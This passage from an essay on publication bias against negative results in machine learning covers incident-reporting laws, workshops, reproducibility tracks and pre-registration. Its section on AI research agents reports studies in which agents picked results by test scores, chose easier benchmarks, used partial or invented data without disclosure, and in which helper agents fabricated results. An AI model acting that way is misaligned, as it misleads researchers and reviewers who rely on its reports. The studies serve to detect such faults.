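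They also want legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. Longpre and others asked companies for this in 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Without it, an outside researcher who finds a failure risks legal action as well as a rejected paper.

A company can also publish how often a model fails without explaining how to make it fail. For the hypothetical filter that blocked 98% of harmful requests, this would tell customers about the 2% it missed while revealing very little to attackers. But nobody could check the number. As METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, a figure given without details can mislead even when its publishers are honest. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and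 publish enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits.

Confidential reports partly solve this problem, because a regulator can see the method and confirm the rate. But the public must trust the regulator, and the unpublished NIST study shows that officials may also have reasons to keep quiet. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a body that would record and publish serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, because he thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes rather than an existential threat to humanity. His view is a reason to doubt the scientists' broader fears, but it doesn't weaken the case for publishing incidents, since engineers also learn from published mistakes.

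These approaches work better together. A company that finds a dangerous flaw could tell a regulator and other affected companies within days, publish the failure rate within weeks, and release the method once the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline has passed. If a failure wouldn't help attackers, the company could publish everything immediately.

The law now requires some of these steps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents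 within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. Under all three laws, incident reports go to officials first, and the public may never see the details. The laws focus on serious harm, so a company can still legally withhold a failed experiment or a study of jobs whose results it didn't like.

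## What have conferences and journals tried, and has it worked?

No law requires researchers to publish failed experiments that caused no harm, so a remedy has to come from the conferences and journals that decide what gets published. Researchers have wanted one for half a century. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave their programs flattering names, wrote about programs they had only partly built, and rarely documented failures carefully. He thought several theses would have been better as reports of what had gone wrong.

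### Outlets that lacked authors

Prechelt (1997), in *Why We Need an Explicit Forum for Negative Results*, tried to create an outlet for negative results through a special section of the Journal of Universal Computer Science. The section had little visible influence on machine learning, and Karl and colleagues don't include it in their 2024 list of outlets. Their list does include an online journal, *Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning*, which had seen little activity in recent years, and a special issue on unexpected results that the data-mining periodical SIGKDD Explorations published around 2010 and never followed up.

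These outlets stopped reviewers from objecting that a method did not outperform existing ones. Authors still had to spend weeks or months on a paper that few people would see and few hiring committees would count. Some of the TESS researchers had dropped a null result because other projects came first, and a journal more willing to publish it would probably not have changed their minds.

### Workshops

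Workshops have lasted better. A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a large conference, with its own organisers and shorter papers. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on unexpected negative results in machine learning, first met at NeurIPS in 2020 and later moved to ICLR, where it met again in 2026. Its early editions gave one prize for the most surprising negative result and another for the best-explained paper. For the 2025 edition, the organisers asked authors to describe a practical use, a solution the literature recommended for it, how that solution failed, and why. "Insights from Negative Results in NLP", a workshop on language processing, also began in 2020.

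The review criteria sensibly include an explanation of the failure, which makes the result useful to others. They also favour failures of existing methods, because an author whose own invention didn't work has no previously recommended solution to report on unless the literature already contained something similar.

A workshop paper takes less work than a full one, because it is shorter and reviewers expect less of it, but it also brings its authors less credit. Organisers do the rest of the work and usually have to compete for a place each year. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting. The negative-results workshops have survived this competition for years, which shows that some researchers want to write such papers and others want to hear them, but not that these papers help anyone's career. Karl and colleagues add that a single workshop a year for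 all of machine learning gives most researchers no realistic chance to publish, and they want similar outlets in smaller subfields.

### Rewarding people who check

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge tried to address the lack of reward for testing other people's claims. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018, inviting researchers to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the challenge was especially valuable for early-career researchers, and teachers at the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. Students therefore did much of the checking, and got training and a publication in return.

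The best submissions tested specific claims, tried them in new settings and explained where they stopped holding, which the organisers found more interesting than a bare verdict of "reproducible" or "not". To attract more of this work, they kept raising the reward. They first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for reproducibility studies, and in 2023 switched to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal. They held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, and in 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

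The new track is as open to failed reproductions as to successful ones, but its standing at NeurIPS is mixed. NeurIPS lists it as one of five "core tracks", alongside the main track. Yet NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says that accepted papers are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings and that authors can present them only in Sydney, one of the conference's three sites in 2026. TMLR's reviewers do most of the reviewing, since a paper must first be accepted there, and a committee then mainly checks that it fits the track.

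TMLR may have had more effect than any of the special venues, because it applies the same criteria to every paper. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, so a method doesn't have to beat the best existing results. The invented team could submit its full table there, provided it claimed only that N helps in mathematics on this model and explained why that might interest someone.

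Many authors publish in TMLR, but mostly for purposes other than reporting negative results. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS invited to its 2026 meeting, 64 came from TMLR. Several have titles that advertise improvements, such as "Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows" and "Unifying and Improving Domain Adaptive Object Detection". Authors still have every reason to report improvements, and NeurIPS may also have picked papers it thought would attract a large audience. Reviewers also don't always follow the journal's rule. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who sent a critique to TMLR because the journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but who still had to argue hard against reviewers who didn't care about the work he was criticising.

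Some specialist conferences have their own versions. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, accepts failed reproductions but excludes papers in which researchers repeat their own experiments with the same set-up. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a challenge in 2026 that asked participants to test how strong a paper's baselines were, including random and trivial ones. McGreivy and Hakim found that most papers on fluid equations lacked this check.

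Such a track can create a bias if failures to reproduce are easier to publish than confirmations. The *Call for Papers* for EASE, a software engineering conference, says that merely reporting a successful reproduction is not sufficient. EASE accepts confirmations that extend the original work, so the bias need not be large. But if other teams repeated the 125 published successes from the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, and journals printed only the failures, readers would see about 59 failures, 16 of them for ideas that really work, and none of the 66 confirmations.

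### Judging the plan before the result

All the measures so far let reviewers see an experiment's results. With pre-registration, researchers commit to a plan before they run the experiment. Journals accept registered reports on the basis of that plan, and in psychology these reports had far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In 2020 and 2021, NeurIPS hosted a workshop where machine learning researchers could submit an experimental plan without results. Karl and colleagues, citing Hofman and others, say that pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning because the field moves fast and researchers need flexibility to keep up.

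Conference review times support the pace argument. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the full-paper deadline at 6 May and the decision date at 24 September, 141 days later. A team that had to wait that long before its first experiment, and then go through a second review of the same length, would wait more than nine months in total. Four new leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so a plan to test "the best current model" could be obsolete before anyone approved it. Competitors could meanwhile run the same experiment and post a preprint. AI is among the most competitive research fields, and Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic study by Bobtcheff and others in which researchers prefer to publish negative results only if competition is not too fierce.

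Pre-registration is also hard to enforce in machine learning, because a team can secretly train a small model overnight and then register a plan in the morning that predicts the result. A medical researcher can't easily do the same with a clinical trial, since it is hard to recruit 150 patients in secret.

Neither problem is as serious for large experiments. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that feedback on a plan should be especially valuable when computing costs are rising, since a reviewer can spot a flaw before the team pays for the run. A team that can afford only one run has more to gain from this feedback and can't quietly run the experiment before submitting its plan. Studies with human participants are similar, which may be why Hong and colleagues registered their trial.

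Karl and colleagues propose a faster version for ordinary papers. Authors would run their experiments as they do now, but the first text they submit would be shorter and describe the idea and set-up without the results. Reviewers would make an initial decision on this text, then check the full paper's soundness and quality before making a final decision.

The scheme would require authors to write a second version of the paper and reviewers to do a second reading, but nobody would have to delay an experiment. It would also help people who expect rejection, as many of the TESS researchers did, because a favourable first decision would show them that their paper had a chance.

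But it would correct only the reviewers' bias. The authors already know the results when they write the first text, so they can choose a set-up that makes those results look good. The invented team could submit a plan for comparing N with E in mathematics without mentioning reading or programming, and reviewers could see the narrow scope as a strength. Reviewers who approved the plan could still find a pretext to reject the paper after seeing that N had lost, unless the conference made their first decision binding except in the case of errors. Reviewers could also often find the result in a preprint.

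A conference could reduce the first of these problems by asking authors to list every benchmark they had run, without the scores. Reviewers would then see that the team had tried three and could ask for all three scores. To hide a benchmark, the team would have to lie, whereas at present it can just leave it out of the paper.

*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting of researchers who study search and recommendation systems, also recommends reviewing papers without their results. It presents approval before data collection as an additional pilot, perhaps better suited to user studies. The report warns that researchers with good results might keep using the established tracks and leave the new one to failed experiments. Readers could then infer from a paper's acceptance in the new track that its method had failed. The report therefore recommends that organisers start with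 a visible and prestigious track at an established conference, so that researchers with good results use it too.

### A track for refutations and critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to correct what they have published. Journal editors can retract a paper or attach a correction. The largest machine learning conferences generally have no process for either, and they can't compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but few people see the comments and no independent expert checks them.

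Even prize-winning papers can need correcting. One that won an award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning claimed that a way of condensing training data also protected people's privacy. Carlini and others replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the conclusion it was meant to support. A paper can also draw the wrong conclusion from sound experiments. Several well-known papers warned that AI models would rapidly degrade as they trained on text from earlier models. Critics showed that the decline depended on discarding all older data at each step, and that it largely disappeared when new data was added to the old.

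The second case explains why Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility". Anyone could have reproduced the decline by making the same assumption. Their track would accept challenges to assumptions, analyses and interpretations, including those of the author's own earlier papers. It would work as follows:

- Reviewers judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim, aims to improve the record, and matters to the field. How influential the criticised paper is counts towards the last of these.
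- They also check that the original authors know about the objections and have had a chance to respond. The original authors may take part in the review in a special role.
- Reviewers may know who wrote the critique, because the evidence can include public exchanges that identify the author.
- The conference links an accepted critique to the paper it criticises, as a journal does with a correction.

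Researchers whose paper is criticised would have to answer in a formal process, whereas now they can ignore a post on social media. They would also gain some protection, because a false accusation would have to get past reviewers.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the existing tracks are enough, since important critiques do get in and occasionally win awards. They respond with the anecdotal evidence, described earlier, of indifferent and hostile reviewers. The second is that petty or vindictive submissions might flood in, but the review criteria and the right of reply seem a reasonable safeguard. The third is that critiques can themselves be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, and suggest strict standards and perhaps several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers.

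That last answer is hard to reconcile with their argument against simply improving peer review. They say that conferences have too few qualified reviewers, that reviewers have only a few weeks, and that deep flaws take much longer to find. A track for critiques would add to the same reviewers' work. It might still work, because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and because it would handle far fewer papers than the main track.

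No major conference appears to have adopted the proposal. The reproducibility track covers part of what Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, but NeurIPS doesn't mention them in its announcement, so their paper may not have influenced it. Reproducibility must be the central focus of a submission, which would exclude many challenges to an interpretation. The claims tested must also come from papers published since 2025, so a refutation of the 2022 privacy paper would be ineligible.

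### "Negative Results" in the main track

NeurIPS went further in 2026 by adding a category for negative results to its main track. Authors now choose one of five contribution types when they submit, and NeurIPS (2026) defines "Negative Results" papers as those whose "main contribution is in understanding a negative result." It adds that the bar for significance and originality is high. Only one other type carries this warning, "Concept & Feasibility", which is for bold ideas too large to validate in one paper.

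The review form is the same for all types, but NeurIPS tells reviewers to interpret it differently for each. For a negative result, their instructions are roughly these:

- **Quality:** it isn't enough that an experiment turned out worse than the authors hoped. They must support the result with deeper analysis, by careful experiments guided by ideas about the cause, by proof, or by both.
- **Significance:** the result should change how researchers approach an important question. A failure of something few people would want doesn't qualify.
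- **Originality:** the result must contradict something people widely believe. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a straight line can't separate two groups whose boundary is curved, which is rigorous and important but surprises nobody.

Authors don't have to offer a remedy, so they can publish a problem as soon as they understand it and leave the solution to others.

The table applies these criteria to some of the failures described earlier. The verdicts come from a plain reading of the guidelines, and reviewers might disagree.

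| Finding | Deeper analysis | Important question | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent fails to learn long gaps (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi) | Yes, a mathematical explanation | Yes | Yes, to most readers in 1994 |
| Sparse autoencoders lose to a linear probe (Google DeepMind) | Partly, with several possible causes | Yes | Yes, the team had predicted the opposite |
| Frequency components add nothing to a deepfake detector | Yes, through matched comparisons | Only for a small group | Slightly |
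| N does not beat E at reading (the invented team) | No | No | No |

A researcher whose own method failed would rarely get a paper accepted under the new type. NeurIPS gives two papers as models for it. One proves that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations of why models work on new data do not hold for neural networks. Both are important, but neither is about a new method that did worse than the methods it was compared with. The new type therefore mainly helps researchers publish the kind of negative result that was already better regarded.

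Asking for surprising failures is reasonable, because most new ideas fail and readers learn little from one more. But it also favors results that are wrong. In the earlier example, a method that readers were 90% sure would work still had a 65% chance of working after it failed a test, so most failures this surprising would be mistakes. If the test detected 99% of working methods instead of 80%, that chance would fall to about 9%. Surprising failures therefore need much stronger tests than ordinary ones, and reviewers can get them by enforcing the requirement for deeper analysis. The guidelines would be better if they also asked for a positive control and for the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected.

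Choosing the type is risky for authors because neither they nor the reviewers can change it after submission. A critical study of an existing method could also be submitted as a "General" paper, since NeurIPS encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods there too. Authors who expect reviewers to dislike negative results may prefer the label under which reviewers are told to take such results seriously. Authors with a solid but unsurprising failure would be unwise to choose a label with a stricter standard.

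NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors chose "Negative Results" or how many of their papers it accepted. Those numbers would show whether the type has any effect, especially if compared with the main track's overall acceptance rate. A very low number of submissions would suggest that the warning had put authors off.

### Set apart or set higher?

A separate venue can provide reviewers who understand what authors are trying to do, but it can also make their papers seem second-rate. The benchmarks track is a hopeful precedent, but companies wanted benchmarks to advertise their models, and refutations don't serve that purpose. A separate track can still be selective. NeurIPS accepted 40 of 496 eligible papers, or about 8%, when it first ran a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field (NeurIPS, 2025). The paper calling for a refutations track was among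 those accepted.

The most important factor seems to be whether researchers reporting failures publish through the same route as successful ones. TMLR publishes negative results alongside positive ones, and papers in the new NeurIPS category belong to the main track. Readers of a journal of negative results, by contrast, know that something failed before they open a paper. If so, the best reforms change the rules for everyone, but they are also the hardest to introduce. Conferences did this by making Limitations sections compulsory, and nearly every author now writes one, while optional measures have stayed small.

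None of this shows that more failures are now published. To show that, somebody would have to track a known set of machine learning experiments, as Franco and colleagues did with survey experiments in the social sciences, and compare how many failures were published before and after a reform. No such count seems to exist.

The opposite fear is that easier publication would give already overworked reviewers too many papers. Submissions to the NeurIPS main track more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, before the conference had any category for negative results. In the example of 1,000 ideas, 125 pass their test, so reviewers would have eight times as many papers to read if researchers also submitted every failure.

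So far, though, outlets for negative results have struggled to find authors, partly because writing up a failure takes work. AI can now do much of the writing, which lowers that barrier. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track scored 100% on a detector of AI-written text. Position papers are unusually easy to generate because they need no experiments, but a careless negative result is not much harder to generate, since a bug can produce one.

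Conferences should keep their standard of evidence and relax only the requirement for a positive result. Reviewers can reject a reported failure that lacks code, a record of the tuning, or an experiment that could have succeeded, and they can do so quickly if the conference requires all three for submission.

Most failures don't need a paper of their own. Karl and colleagues suggest that successful papers include a short account of what was tried without success, if necessary in an appendix. They cite such a section in a well-known paper on software that finds objects in images (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018). They don't want reviewers to give credit for these accounts, because authors with no failures to report would lose out and others might invent "fake failures". They also want competition winners to describe their failed attempts. The organisers of iWildCam, a 2022 contest to analyse photographs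 from wildlife cameras, encouraged participants to do this. Winners are sure of a publication, so they can be honest without risking one, and they have usually tried many things that didn't work.

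## Does research done by AI make the bias better or worse?

AI could reduce the under-reporting of failures or add to it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks, can write up a failed experiment with little effort and keep a log of everything it ran. But the model learned about science from a literature with few reports of failure, and an agent can run many experiments and report only the best results. In the few tests so far, some agents picked favourable results and others openly reported failures, so whether agents report failures seems to depend largely on how people set them up.

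### Failures that a machine can search

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that AI could reduce the bias. Its author, Sungmin Lee, thinks leaving failures unpublished used to make sense, because finding a relevant one took longer than repeating the experiment. A language model can search a large collection in seconds, so a record of failures would now be worth keeping. Such a record could also improve the models. Lee cites chemists who made a model better at predicting reactions by including failed ones in its training.

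In terms of Lee's three classes, described earlier, a sound experiment with a negative result is almost always informative, but a flawed one is worth recording only if other people are likely to repeat the mistake. Lee warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current under-reporting.

Lee proposes to test the idea on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Models would read each trial's plan and estimate its chance of success under one of five conditions: with no other records, with related successes, with related failures, with both, or with both and each failure sorted by cause. Lee expects the successes alone to make the estimates worse and the sorted failures to make them best, but acknowledges that the paper has no empirical support of its own. Lee also doesn't settle why researchers would contribute their failures, the problem that left earlier outlets short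 of authors.

### Learning from a one-sided literature

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI will make the same shortage of reported failures more harmful. One example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Early studies supported the theory, but a large replication in many laboratories found little sign of the effect. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose new research on the theory without inventing any facts. Other systems might then cite that proposal as independent support for the theory.

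Chauhan measures the shortage with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

The gap is 56 percentage points in psychology (92% − 36%), about 60 in drug discovery and about 35 in cancer biology. These are rough figures from older attempts to repeat human research, so they show that the literature is too positive but don't measure how AI affects it.

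The paper's claim that AI more than doubles the distortion rests on assumed numbers. Chauhan supposes that retrieving papers multiplies the bias by 1.4, writing about them by 1.3, and automated evaluation by 1.2, which gives 2.18. Related studies suggested these values, but nobody measured them in an AI research system. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation could never show that AI reduces the bias. The paper also defines the index inconsistently, first as the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and later as that product times the psychology gap, which gives 1.22.

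Chauhan also cites more direct evidence from a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned these problems. If models overlook published corrections, publishing more failures may not be enough.

Lee and Chauhan both want failures recorded in a form that machines can search, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Lee thinks AI makes such a record useful, while Chauhan thinks AI makes it dangerous not to have one, and both could be right.

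### Agents that pick the best result

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine learning research from idea to finished paper. The study uses a newly invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training.

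Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems use test scores to choose which results to report. Each system had to pick one of five candidate results. Researchers are supposed to make this choice from training and validation data and keep the test data for a final check. The experiment reversed the ranking of the test scores but left the training and validation scores alone, so an unbiased system would have chosen as before. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate that scored worst on that data nearly half the time.

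The cause was a design fault in both systems, where a language model scores the candidates and its inputs include their test results. Developers could remove those results, although a system might still favour good results in other ways. The AI Scientist v2 also chose easier benchmarks when it was given the record for each one, and both systems often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without disclosing this in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system looked at test answers during training or deliberately chose a measure that made its results look better.

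People who read only the finished papers would probably miss such faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them in a balanced set of sound and faulty projects, where some of the faults had been planted. The model was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its instructions described the faults to look for, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

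Logs could also make it possible to count abandoned experiments. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs for research done by AI. The rule would have to cover every run on a question, or a researcher could start an agent twenty times and submit the log of the best run.

### Agents that report failure

AI can also produce a negative result that reviewers accept. For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to the 2025 "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop on negative results. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance. Lu and colleagues then withdrew it, as they had promised to do with any AI-written paper.

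This doesn't show that AI would report failures without prompting. Lu and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme, and people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical papers would get about two acceptances on average, and one or none about a fifth of the time. Lu and colleagues judged none of the system's three papers good enough for the main conference.

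In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables differs from the data a model was trained on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in model credits and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

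The agents didn't hide their failures. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and seven of the 11 who gave an answer about likely failures expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate their results. The logs and code showed no sign of this. The agents started with ambitious claims, tested them, and dropped them when the tests failed. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which was instructed to check, caught the error.

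The failures were poor evidence against the ideas, because the agents gave up after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

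Weak tests like these can lead researchers to abandon good ideas. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, suppose the tests detect only 20% of the ideas that work instead of 80%. Researchers would then abandon 80 of the 100 good ideas instead of 20, and 8.6% of the reported failures would be wrong instead of 2.3%. Most of the agents' negative results probably belong in Lee's class of flawed experiments, so publishing them would add little knowledge.

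The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but its tests were again too small. The evidence still covers only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the graders are co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers, and that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

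These results don't contradict those of Luo and colleagues, whose systems had a scoring step that rewarded good test results. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so we can't tell which difference made these agents more honest. But an honest agent can still mislead readers if it stops testing too early.

### More papers for each reviewer

Reviewers need time to check even well-tested failures. Lee says that submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and ICLR's fact sheets (2025, 2026) are consistent with this. The 2024 counts below are the 2025 counts minus the increases that ICLR reported that year.

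| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Share accepted | 31% | 32% | 27% |

ICLR doubled its pool of reviewers in 2025, but the workload per reviewer rose in 2026. The average reviewer handled 2.6 papers in 2025. In 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each, according to the conference's retrospective.

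AI-written papers explain only part of the growth. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detector classified more than half of the text as AI-generated in only 9% of the 2026 submissions, or about 1,800 papers. Even if none of those papers would have existed without AI, they would account for less than a quarter of the year's increase. The detector can't measure how many other authors used AI to run experiments faster. It also classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, so AI may be changing reviewing more than writing.

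*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how the two changes could reinforce each other. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, which takes more effort and may go unrecognised. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on shortcuts such as its presentation or an automated score. Both groups can use AI for either option. The table gives an author's average payoff in the paper's main example, where an acceptance is worth 1 and the effort of doing the work is subtracted.

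| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who use shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Work designed for acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If y is the share of reviews that rely on shortcuts and x the share of authors who aim for acceptance, then

authors' gain from aiming for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4y

reviewers' gain from taking shortcuts = −0.2 + 0.4x

Authors do better by aiming for acceptance than by exploring once more than a quarter of reviews rely on shortcuts. Once more than half of authors aim for acceptance, they add enough work that reviewers do better by taking shortcuts. The community can therefore settle into a stable state with exploration and careful reviews, or into one with neither. In the second state, an author or reviewer who changes alone gains nothing.

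Discovery suffers in the second state if

chance of acceptance × value of an accepted paper

is lower there than in the first. Liu and colleagues assume a 65% chance of acceptance in both states and a value of 0.6 for papers designed for acceptance, compared with 1 for exploratory ones. The conference then publishes as many papers as before but loses 40% of their scientific value. If they set the first value at 1.2 instead, the second state is 20% better. The loss therefore comes from an assumption about the papers, and the model explains only why such a loss could persist.

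Faster paper production could draw authors away from exploratory work even in a community with careful reviewers. In Liu and colleagues' model, authors who can write two papers designed for acceptance in the time one exploratory paper takes get a reward of 0.70 from careful reviewers, compared with 0.45 for exploring. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning, not a forecast for any conference. Their numbers are illustrative, and real authors and reviewers have more than two options. The model also doesn't include negative results, but a report of a failure would probably fare like exploratory work, because only a careful reviewer would see that the controls were good.

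In the same example, a conference could restore careful reviewing by guaranteeing a careful assessment for more than 75% of submissions, or by giving careful reviewers a reward worth more than a fifth as much as an acceptance. Both would be expensive, and even with the money, the conference might not find enough careful reviewers. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* describes the number of experts needed as the fundamental challenge of expert review, and notes that researchers at the very start of their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design.
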